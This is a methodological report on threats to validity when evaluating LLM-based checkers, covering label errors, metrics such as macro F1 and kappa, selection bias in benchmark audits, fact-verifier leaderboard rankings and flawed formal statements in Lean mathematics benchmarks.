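# Threats to validity when evaluating an LLM-based checker

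## What a checker's accuracy score depends on

An LLM-based checker is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to judge, for example, whether a document supports a claim, whether a formal statement matches the mathematics it came from, whether code is vulnerable to attack, or whether an answer is good. Developers usually compare checkers by accuracy, the share of test items on which a checker's verdict matches the answer key. High accuracy may mean that the checker is good, but it may also result from the choice of test items, mistakes in the answer key, or the particular language model the checker was using at the time. Researchers call these alternative explanations, and anything else that could make a study's conclusion wrong, *threats to validity*.

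### From a test item to a published score

A checker might read a document and a claim and answer "supported" or "unsupported". One test item might pair a city's press release, which says that a bridge will reopen in May if inspectors find no new cracks, with the claim "The bridge will reopen in May". Someone collects the press release and writes the claim, or has a language model write it. Annotators then read the pair and each choose a verdict. The builders of the benchmark (the test set) combine those verdicts into one *reference label*, the answer-key entry often called ground truth. An evaluator then runs the checker, and the published score is the fraction of items on which its verdict matches the label.

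The path has four weak points: the source of the items, the reference label, the annotators, and the *backbone model*, which is the language model inside the checker, excluding its prompts and code. Whether the bridge item shows a problem with the label or with the annotators' agreement depends on the benchmark's instructions. If they require a claim to keep the document's conditions, the label "supported" is a *label error*, meaning it is wrong under the benchmark's own definition. If they don't mention conditions, two careful annotators can defend opposite verdicts, which makes the claim and document an *ambiguous item*.

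The same prompts can give very different accuracy scores when the checker's backbone model changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) held 419 test items fixed and changed only the model that judged them. Accuracy rose from 0.463 with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.617 with a 4-billion-parameter one. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn that commercial models can also change unannounced under the same version name.

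An evaluator can test the bridge-claim checker on their own test set or on a *third-party benchmark*, which is a test set that other people built. The checker's developers cannot shape a third-party benchmark, knowingly or not, around what their system does well. But they inherit its labels, including the wrong ones, and its definition of "supported", which may differ from the one their users have in mind.

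*Contamination*, the presence of benchmark items or labels in a model's training data, can also inflate a checker's accuracy score. A contaminated backbone model could reproduce the stored verdict on the bridge claim without comparing the claim with the press release. Evaluators can seldom rule this out because, as Baltes and colleagues point out, developers often don't disclose training data even for models they call open. When Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues reviewed the question in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), researchers had largely not measured how much contamination inflates the scores of LLM judges in particular, although several studies had found that leading models had memorised parts of popular benchmarks.

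### Four types of validity

*Experimentation in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2024) sorts threats to validity into four types, and much of the research on checkers uses this scheme. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) summarises the types in terms that are easy to apply to the running example.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measurement reflects the concept it stands for. Here the concept is support, and the measurement is whether the checker's verdict matches the label. *Internal validity* is the extent to which an observed effect comes from the thing under study and nothing else. If a new prompt appears to raise the score, internal validity depends on whether the prompt caused the increase. *External validity* is the extent to which the finding holds for other documents, models and settings. *Conclusion validity*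 is the extent to which the data justify the conclusion, especially statistically. For example, a two-point lead on 200 items may be luck.

Construct validity is the hardest of these to define. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, describe three kinds of threat to it, and the bridge benchmark could have any of them. The definition of the concept may be inadequate, for example if it doesn't say whether a claim that drops a condition counts as unsupported. The measurement may cover too little of the concept, as it would if every unsupported claim in the set contained a wrong number and none dropped a condition. Or the measurement may misrepresent the concept systematically. Sjøberg and Bergersen distinguish this last kind of bias from bias in the internal-validity sense, which undermines an inference about cause and effect, but they note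 that the first can lead to the second.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of teams of language models that was meant to count false assertions. The judge instead counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including statements that merely reported a teammate's mistake. This mismatch was correlated with the experimental treatment, so it biased the comparison between conditions instead of adding noise to all of them. A better judge would not have helped, because labels from three capable models reproduced the failure when they were scored in the original way.

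This report has to let a single threat fall under several types, because the four weak points do not match the four types one to one. Gomes and colleagues did the same when they classified the threats that software engineering papers report.

| Weak point | How it could affect the support checker | Validity type |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the items | The test uses press releases, the users have medical records | External |
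| | The backbone model met the items in training | Internal |
| Reference label | The label "supported" ignores a condition in the document | Construct |
| | The label errors happen to favour one of two checkers | Internal |
| Annotators | Each annotator applies a private rule about conditions | Construct |
| | Careless labels blur a real difference between checkers | Conclusion |
| Backbone model | A newer model, and no improvement in the prompt, raised the score | Internal |
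| | The result disappears with the next model | External |

### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

A checker can have high accuracy and still get many of the rarer cases wrong when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 pairs, 800 labeled "supported" and 200 labeled "unsupported". The checker calls 180 pairs unsupported and agrees with the label on 140 of them. It therefore raises 40 false alarms and misses 60 of the 200 unsupported claims, but it still matches the label on 900 pairs, for an accuracy of 0.90.

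*Precision* is the share of the checker's verdicts for a class that are right. For "unsupported", it is 140 out of 180, or 0.78. *Recall* is the share of the items in a class that the checker finds, which for "unsupported" is 140 out of 200, or 0.70. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It is 0.74 for "unsupported" and 0.94 for "supported", the easier class. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here 0.84, so the rare class weighs as much as the common one. A useless program that always answers "supported" would have an accuracy of 0.80 on this benchmark but a macro F1 of 0.44.

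Agreement between annotators needs a similar correction, because two people who both choose "supported" most of the time will often agree by accident. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts that accidental agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose one annotator marks 80% of the claims as supported, the other marks 82%, and they agree on 90% of the items. Then p_e = 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.692, and κ = 0.208/0.308, about 0.68. If both had split their verdicts evenly, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

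Kappa also indicates how much room a benchmark leaves for improvement. Yang and colleagues compared judge models with human annotators on PandaLM, a set of paired answers to general questions, where the human kappa was 0.920 and the best judge reached 0.753. On 200 examples from a technical question-answering set, the human kappa was 0.562 and the best judge exceeded it at 0.620. A higher score on those 200 examples would be hard to interpret, because people often disagreed on the answers.

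### What agreement with human labels can establish

Chehbouni and colleagues base a broader criticism on measurement theory, which social scientists developed for concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence. The framework has four levels. The first is a background concept with all its everyday meanings, which in our example is "support". Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, perhaps "every part of the claim follows from the document alone". They then choose a procedure for measuring it, and the procedure produces scores. The scores are valid if they reflect the systematised concept. Random error, which varies from one repetition to the next, makes scores less reliable, while systematic error, which repeating the measurement does not remove, makes them less valid.

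Early work on LLM judges mostly argued that if a judge's scores correlate with human scores, the judge must be measuring the same thing. Measurement theorists call this *convergent validity*. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the argument is only as good as the human scores. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found undefined criteria and instructions too vague for annotators to interpret alike. They also examined how later papers used SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries that became a standard reference for judges. SummEval's annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5 under a written definition of fluency. Of three later papers that tested LLM judges on the benchmark, only one used that definition, and that paper confused fluency with "disfluency", a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, and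 the third gave none. The later papers also changed the rating scales and had their judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs. Correlating the judges' scores with the human scores therefore partly compares answers to different questions.

A judge can also fail in ways that correlation does not reveal. *Content validity* requires the measurement to cover every relevant aspect of the concept. *Discriminant validity* requires it to exclude other concepts, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which language models mixed up fluency with relevance. *Face validity* requires only that the measurement look plausible, which language models easily achieve because their explanations tend to read well even when wrong.

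Their position paper draws on a selective reading of the literature, and the models in the studies it cites are now old. It gives good reason not to treat agreement as sufficient proof, but it doesn't measure how far any given judge falls short. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a more recent experiment that tested seven judges in four domains on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, a task similar to the bridge example. They edited some claims only in wording, which should have left the verdict unchanged. Other edits changed what the claim asserted, as human annotators confirmed, and should have changed the verdict.

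When the researchers set the judges' thresholds so that all were about equally steady, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Most earlier tests measured only the first figure, and a program that always gives the same answer would score 100% on it. The judges more often missed edits that made a claim more certain, such as deleting "if inspectors find no new cracks", than edits that widened a claim's scope.

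Existing benchmarks had mostly failed to reveal this, and Chen and colleagues think the labels are part of the reason. In five public sets where the task was to choose between two texts, simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, while guessing would reproduce about half. One of these sets, RewardBench, was built with the preferred answer no longer than its rival, to try to remove the usual advantage of long answers. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

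### How label errors change the score

Even with a sound definition of support, some labels will be wrong. The effect is easy to calculate for a task with two possible verdicts. Let *a* be the probability that the checker is truly right about an item, and let *e* be the probability that the label is wrong. Assume for now that the two are independent, so that the checker is no more and no less likely to err where the label does. Verdict and label match if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e). They also match if both are wrong, because with only two verdicts there is only one way to be wrong, and this has probability (1 − a)e. Measured accuracy is therefore

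m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.07, the measured accuracy is 0.837 + 0.007 = 0.844. The evaluator would count 156 of every 1,000 items as the checker's mistakes, but in 63 of those cases the checker is right and the label is wrong.

Label errors lower even a perfect checker's score, and they lower it more on the rarer class. If a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are truly unsupported, and 7% of its labels are flipped at random, a perfect checker's accuracy would be 0.93. The benchmark would label 242 pairs "unsupported", but 56 of them would really be supported, so the checker's recall on that class would be 0.77.

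Whether label errors matter depends on how accurate the checker is. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) describes labels from users or outside adjudicators that contained more errors than the best spam filters made. When the label error rate *e* exceeds the checker's true error rate, 1 − *a*, most of the checker's apparent errors are errors in the labels.

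If the label error rate is known, the formula can be solved for true accuracy, a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e). Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many imperfectly labelled items are needed to match one perfectly labelled item. With the figures used here, a comparison of variances gives about two. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, extends the approach to precision, recall and the F-score.

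Comparisons between checkers are more robust than the scores themselves, as long as independence holds. The formula can be rewritten as m = e + (1 − 2e)a. When two checkers are scored on the same benchmark, the first term cancels, so the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − 2e). With 7% label errors the factor is 0.86, so checkers with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88 would have expected scores of 0.844 and 0.827. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, and the order stays the same, as it does for any error rate below one half. The order can reverse only if the label errors favour one checker, or by chance.

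Label errors favour a checker that makes the same mistakes. Without the assumption of independence, measured accuracy is *a* + *e* − 2*x*, where *x* is the share of all items on which the checker is right and the label is wrong. A checker with a true accuracy of 0.90 could then score anywhere from 0.83 to 0.97 when 7% of the labels are wrong. Suppose the weaker of our two checkers repeats the label's mistake on 35 of the 70 mislabelled items in a set of 1,000, while the stronger one does so on only 7. The weaker checker now scores 0.88 and the stronger still scores 0.844. The weaker checker scores higher whenever the stronger one is right on over 10 more of the mislabelled items than the weaker one is, because 10 items is half of the true gap between them.

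Labels written by a language model can share mistakes with the system they are used to test. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the same generator labelled both the training data and the test data of a classifier, so both carried the same kind of error. As a check, a model from another family relabelled all 1,065 test items. It agreed with the original labels on 96.5% of them, and the disputed items accounted for 11% of the classifier's mistakes. This offers some reassurance, though two language models can also make the same mistakes.

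Label errors have reversed model rankings in practice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly removed correctly labelled items from well-known test sets, increasing the share of mislabelled ones, and looked for the point at which two models changed places. Where label errors were common, a user who trusted the original labels was more likely to pick a model that was worse on the corrected ones. Audits of the labels in published fact-checking benchmarks have since reversed rankings of LLM-based checkers too.

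Even when the labels are unbiased, chance can rank two checkers in the wrong order if the gap between their accuracies is small and the test is small. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions of judge models, and only two differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Independent label errors make this problem worse because they shrink the measured gap but leave its random scatter almost unchanged. The scatter depends mostly on how often the checkers disagree, which label errors don't affect. Suppose two checkers with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88 disagree on 100 of 1,000 items. The better one would score lower in roughly 2 tests out of 100 with perfect labels, and in roughly 4 with 7% label errors. The evaluator would need about 35% more items to restore the original odds.

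## Fact verifiers: correcting the labels changes the ranking

A fact verifier is an LLM-based checker that decides whether a document supports a claim, as in the bridge example. Developers use fact verifiers to find invented statements in summaries and chatbot answers, and to reward language models for accuracy during training. They often compare verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard that combines 11 datasets of claims labelled by people. The leaderboard scores a verifier on each dataset by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The final score is the plain average over the 11 datasets.

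*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact and listed as a limitation its assumption that the human labels were highly accurate and left little room for ambiguity. Later that year, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) audited a sample of such labels and found that correcting them changed which verifiers looked best.

### An audit of 1,749 claims

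Seo and colleagues drew claims from 14 benchmarks, the 11 in LLM-AggreFact and three others. The three others are SciFact, which has claims about scientific findings; Hover, whose claims require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles; and CoverBench, which has claims about complicated material such as financial tables. They aimed for 100 claims from most benchmarks and 300 each from Hover and CoverBench. Half the claims had the label "attributable", meaning that the document supports the claim, and half "not attributable".

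Before the audit, the researchers showed each claim, without its document, to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and kept only the claims it classed as verifiable. "This is not considered overpopulation", for example, is unverifiable because it doesn't explain what "this" is. They also dropped claims that nearly copied the document. The first filter removed about 42% of the claims and the second another 3%. The first filter's effect varied widely between datasets. In samples of 100, 94 claims from Reveal passed but only 15 from RAGTruth. Seo and colleagues therefore warn against applying their error rate to the original benchmarks, which still contain the claims they filtered out.

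Annotating a claim took about four minutes, so the researchers used language models to choose which claims people would see. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) each gave a verdict and explained it. On 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the reference label. Three LLM judges then checked whether the explanation for each dissenting verdict covered every important part of the claim, led logically to the verdict, and justified each step. A claim went to human annotators only if all three judges approved, which left 344 of the 1,749 claims, or 19.7%.

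The annotators were five of the paper's authors. Two of them read each claim along with the model's reasoning and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. If neither saw anything debatable, they counted the claim as mislabelled when both accepted the reasoning and as a model error when both rejected it. They treated the remaining claims as ambiguous.

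In the first round the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, without correction for chance. They reviewed 171 claims to separate slips from real differences of opinion. In the end they classed 117 claims as mislabelled (6.7% of the whole pool), 159 as ambiguous (9.1%) and 68 as model errors.

The most common cause of ambiguity, in 37.7% of cases, was missing or indirect context, for example when the claim includes a person's full name and the document doesn't. Another 29.6% involved language, such as a vague phrase or a sentence with two readings. In 20.1%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge. For example, one claim was clearly supported only if the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Numbers caused 10.1%, as when a figure is 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim. A few cases fit none of these groups.

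The researchers corrected the 117 wrong labels and set the 159 ambiguous claims aside. They call the remaining 1,590 claims ClearFacts and the ambiguous ones GrayFacts.

### MiniCheck falls from second to fifth

Seo and colleagues ranked nine verifiers by macro F1, first on the whole pool with its original labels and then on ClearFacts. Eight were general language models given instructions but no worked examples. The ninth, MiniCheck, is a small model trained specifically for fact verification. In the table, "R1" marks models trained further on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

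| Verifier | Whole pool, original labels (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 |
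| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck's score rose by 7.8 points, but seven of the other eight verifiers rose by 10 to 13, and three of them overtook it. Its 3.7-point lead over R1-Llama became a 0.5-point deficit. That deficit could easily be due to chance, as could MiniCheck's original lead over o1, which was 0.7 points, or about 12 claims. Its 4.2-point deficit to o1 on ClearFacts is too large to be due to chance.

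Removing the ambiguous claims was enough to put o1 ahead of MiniCheck. If macro F1 is treated as a rough share of correct verdicts, MiniCheck had matched the original labels on about 31% of GrayFacts and o1 on about 9%. The difference is about 34 claims, nearly three times MiniCheck's original lead. The two R1 models overtook MiniCheck only after the 117 labels were also corrected.

MiniCheck still ranked second of the nine verifiers on the part of ClearFacts that came from LLM-AggreFact, with 86.7 against 88.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85.4 for o1. Its main weakness was CoverBench, where it scored 60.0 and o1 scored 81.9. The overall ranking therefore also depends on how many claims of each kind the researchers included. Someone who only needs to check news summaries might still reasonably choose MiniCheck.

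The audit affects some of Godbole and Jia's findings more than others. They found that two verifiers with similar balanced accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of MiniCheck, often rejected different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by either verifier were rejected by both. That comparison doesn't use the labels, so label errors don't affect it. But Godbole and Jia also concluded that GPT-4 Turbo underestimates how many unsupported claims appear in TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of interview summaries, which assumes the labels are correct. Of the 50 "not attributable" labels that Seo and colleagues sampled from this dataset, at least 19 were wrong or ambiguous, so part of the apparent underestimate may come from the labels.

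### Why auditing only disagreements favours the checker

Seo and colleagues' annotators never looked at the other 1,405 claims. All four screening models had agreed with the label on about 1,050 of those claims.

When a task has only two verdicts, this design favours the models that select the items. If a checker disagrees with a label and the auditors change the label, the new one must match the checker's verdict, so the correction can only raise that checker's score. Removing a disputed item as ambiguous also raises the score. But when the checker's verdict and the label are both wrong, nobody examines the item, and the wrong verdict still counts as correct.

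The checker in the earlier example has a true accuracy of 0.90 and a measured accuracy of 0.844. It is right on 63 of the 70 mislabelled items in a set of 1,000, so a perfect audit of its disagreements with the labels corrects those 63. Its score rises to 0.907, slightly above its true accuracy, because the audit misses the seven items where the checker agrees with a wrong label.

The bias grows when the checker tends to repeat the label's mistakes. Suppose it does so on 35 of the 70 items. Its original score of 0.90 is then exactly right, because 35 wrong answers marked correct offset 35 correct answers marked wrong. The audit fixes only the correct answers marked wrong, so the score rises to 0.935 and becomes less accurate, even though every correction was justified. Any label that the auditors change by mistake inflates the score further.

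Medical researchers call this procedure *discrepancy analysis*. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference test and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, says this is typically not recommended because the resulting estimates are biased. Researchers can still investigate disagreements if they keep the findings separate from the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* retested samples with conflicting results and reported the findings, but did not recalculate the panel's accuracy.

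### Did the screening models shape the new ranking?

Seo and colleagues left their four screening models out of the ranking to avoid favouring them. This helps only partly, because other language models tend to judge claims in similar ways. On the LLM-AggreFact part of the data, correcting the labels raised the screening models' scores by 8.1 points on average and those of the eight other general models by 7.2. o1 also gained 8.1, while MiniCheck gained 5.1. The gains may be legitimate, since better labels should help all capable models. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came instead from the screening models' influence on the labels.

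On ClearFacts, o1 leads MiniCheck by about 67 claims. If an uninspected claim has a wrong label, and o1 agrees with that label while MiniCheck gets the claim right, correcting the label would narrow the gap by two. About 34 such errors, or 2.4% of the uninspected claims, would close the gap, provided that no undiscovered errors favoured MiniCheck. By the same rough calculation, about 14 would bring MiniCheck level with R1-Qwen2.5, and only four would bring it level with R1-Llama. Seo and colleagues say that preliminary experiments suggested few problems among the claims they didn't inspect, but they give no figure. o1's lead over MiniCheck is fairly safe, but MiniCheck could easily have finished third or fourth.

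The screening models also leaned towards "attributable", so most of the labels challenged in the audit were "not attributable". The pool was evenly split at the start, but ClearFacts is 56% attributable. Of 47 "not attributable" claims from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries in LLM-AggreFact, at most 21 kept their label. The lean depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, as in the screening, GPT-4o labelled 83% to 91% of the claims in the four main ambiguity groups attributable. With nine worked examples, it labelled only 56% to 67% that way. Screening with the nine-example prompt would probably have sent a different set of claims to the annotators.

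Selection by disagreement also helps explain the very low scores on GrayFacts, where o1 scored 9.4, far worse than random guessing. Each claim entered GrayFacts because at least one capable model had disagreed with its label, so we would expect similar models to score far below chance. Seo and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that benchmarks differ in how they label ambiguous cases.

### The re-adjudication of QAGS-C and SummEval

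In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used a design more exposed to this bias, because they scored the same models that had selected the disputed cases. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported content in the 235 news summaries in QAGS-C and the 1,600 in SummEval. The two models and the original label did not all agree on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the researchers then re-judged all 41 and the first 100 of the 242.

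The adjudicators first worked separately, but both saw the original label, each model's reasons and the words that each model had marked as unsupported. They applied their own definitions of unsupported content. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, it was settled by a majority of five votes, one each from the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out in these cases, so if the two models agreed, their shared label became the final one.

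Where both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases (71%) and 55 of 63 SummEval cases (87%). Where only one model disagreed, they sided with Gemini in 6 of 8 QAGS-C cases and 20 of 27 SummEval cases, but with GPT-5 Mini in only 1 of 12 and 3 of 10. After the corrections, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. GPT-5 Mini gained less because each correction in favor of Gemini alone turned a GPT-5 Mini answer previously scored as correct into an error.

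Atasoy and colleagues suggest that seeing the models' reasons influenced the adjudicators' decisions. No comparison group judged the summaries without seeing those reasons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

For SummEval, the researchers assumed that the 142 conflicts nobody re-judged had the same proportions as the first 100, which were not a random sample. The published gains don't match that assumption either. In the 100 cases, GPT-5 Mini gained 58 correct verdicts and lost 20. Scaled up to all 242 conflicts, that would raise its accuracy on the 1,600 summaries by about 5.7 points, but the paper reports 2.3. The same calculation gives Gemini a gain of about 10.9 points, compared with the reported 3.8. The paper's QAGS-C accuracies do match its counts, so they are safer evidence.

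This audit also moved the labels in the opposite direction from Seo and colleagues' audit. It raised the share of QAGS-C summaries with unsupported content from 51.9% to 56.2%, whereas Seo and colleagues found that many news-summary claims were better supported than their labels indicated. The two audits used different data, screening models, and standards for what counts as support, and an audit's estimate of the label error rate can depend on all three.

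### An earlier audit with blind experts

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had already used language models to find label errors. They combined the verdicts of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, on 640 items from four datasets. Two of the authors then judged every item on which the combined verdict differed from the original label, without seeing either one. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset.

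These blinded experts overturned about 46% of the disputed labels. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators, who were not blinded, overturned 54% in QAGS-C and 78% in SummEval. Blinding may explain part of the difference, but the later study also used stronger models and different datasets.

Blinding doesn't remove the selection bias, because Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it. On the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models. Its first place is open to doubt because its outputs were used to select the disputed items. Several language models that weren't used in the screening improved almost as much, though their judgments may be similar to GPT-4's.

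DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second to eighth after the labels were corrected. The researchers had trained it on other items from the same four datasets, using the original labels, errors included. Among the texts whose labels the experts changed, 58% were consistent with their source, but DeBERTa-v3 called only 36% consistent, almost the same share as on the other items. It had apparently learned from the original labels to call too many texts inconsistent, which raised its score when it was graded against those labels.

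### Results on current models

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard still uses the original labels. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's top five systems had average scores between 78.5 and 79.5 in November 2026. These systems are "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. The GauntletScore system, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines several models and scored 79.51, compared with 79.45 for the leader, nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson call the two statistically indistinguishable.

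The order of those two could depend on a single label. GauntletScore's biggest advantage is on AggreFact-CNN, whose test set has only 57 unsupported claims. Because the leaderboard weights all 11 datasets equally, each of these claims is worth 0.08 points of the final average, more than the gap between the two systems. Seo and colleagues' audit removed or changed more than half of the labels on claims of this kind, although their sample was small and filtered. Bad labels probably don't fully explain GauntletScore's advantage on this dataset. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 claims that it got right and one of its component models got wrong, and in eight of them the correct answer depended on noticing a single wrong detail in a long summary. However, AI agents did that reading, and no person checked it.

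Label problems may also explain why no leading system does well on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. They all score between 59% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. In Seo and colleagues' sample, at least 21 of the 50 "not attributable" labels from ExpertQA were wrong or ambiguous. On the claims that remained after filtering, all but the smallest of the 12 general models they tested scored between 72 and 85, even without worked examples. The comparison is loose because the two sets of scores use different measures and the filter had removed many vague claims, but it suggests that better verifiers alone might not raise the leaderboard's ExpertQA scores much.

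*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested two newer models on ClearFacts, both versions of the open-weight Qwen3.5 (2026). Given a few worked examples and asked to judge each claim directly, the larger version scored 86.2 and the smaller 87.6. A year earlier, o1 had scored 88.7 with worked examples, although the prompts were different. The lack of progress could mean that scores are nearing a limit set by the remaining label problems. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors made by their own system, which splits claims into parts before checking them. The two main causes were flawed or ambiguous labels and the system's excessive strictness. Because this check covered only errors, it too would have missed mistakes that the system shared with the labels.

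Some newer benchmarks put more work into their labels from the start. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) collected up to six human annotations per item. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) avoids selection by disagreement by having two further annotators relabel a sample of 50 claims. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them, but with only 50 claims, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The new annotators also saw the passage the original judgement was based on, so they would probably have missed cases where the first annotators had chosen the wrong evidence.

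## Checkers of formal mathematics: a stricter definition reverses the result

Seo and colleagues changed the ranking of fact verifiers by correcting wrong labels and setting aside debatable claims. In formal mathematics, a 2026 study reversed the ranking of two checkers, mostly by using a stricter definition of a correct answer.

### What a proof assistant leaves unchecked

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to translate the theorem from ordinary language into Lean. The kernel checks the proof against that translation, without access to the original text.

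One Lean benchmark misstates a textbook exercise. The original exercise is to show that any root of a given polynomial, whose last term is √11, also solves an equation with rational coefficients of degree at most 80. The Lean version has 11 in place of √11 and "less than 80" in place of "at most 80". The kernel would accept a proof of this version, even though it would be about a different polynomial.

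Lean's conventions can also cause subtler errors. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 and division by zero both give 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement of the problem was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

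A Lean statement is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as the original text. Few people can read both Lean and informal mathematics, so researchers usually ask an LLM to judge faithfulness, especially when they grade *autoformalisers*, the models that translate text into Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared one such judge with Lean experts. The judge approved the translations of 97.5% of a set of competition problems, and the experts approved 62.7%. The comparison was uneven, because the autoformaliser had 128 attempts at each problem and the experts looked only at the first one that Lean accepted. When the autoformaliser had a single attempt, the judge approved 49.6%, fewer than the experts' 55.3%. The judge used a model from 2024, but the result explains why researchers wanted a benchmark for judges.

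### One pair of benchmarks, several error rates

The benchmark reuses two older ones. miniF2F has 488 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions, and ProofNet has 371 undergraduate textbook exercises. Each problem comes with a text and a formal statement that a person wrote. Both were designed to test programs that find proofs, and for years researchers mostly accepted the formal statements without question.

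In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an autoformaliser and used LLM judges to grade it. To learn how far they could trust the judges, they had experts check all 859 formal statements in miniF2F and ProofNet against their natural-language texts. The six annotators were doctoral candidates with experience of Lean. Two read each statement independently, and a third, more senior annotator settled disagreements. The paper doesn't report how often the first two agreed. Annotators who marked a statement "incorrect" had to explain the discrepancy in writing.

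The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements. The researchers released the 859 texts, statements and verdicts as a new benchmark, ConsistencyCheck, which uses these errors as test items.

Even the number of errors in ConsistencyCheck is uncertain. The two percentages imply about 223 unfaithful statements, but *Sage* (2026), which describes a newer autoformaliser, counts 289 in the benchmark. The difference may come from miniF2F problems whose Lean statement contains an answer that the text doesn't give. Chen and colleagues' annotators also marked these as incorrect, but the published 16.4% may leave them out.

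Ospanov and colleagues found far more errors in miniF2F than Chen and colleagues did. They report mismatches between text and Lean in more than half of the problems and errors in about 40% of the formal statements, and they rewrote over 300 statements. Most of the difference probably comes from what each group counted as an error. Chen and colleagues asked whether the Lean statement captured the meaning of the text beside it. Ospanov and colleagues asked whether a contestant at a mathematical Olympiad would earn credit for the original problem by proving the Lean statement, so they counted anything that made the problem easier as an error.

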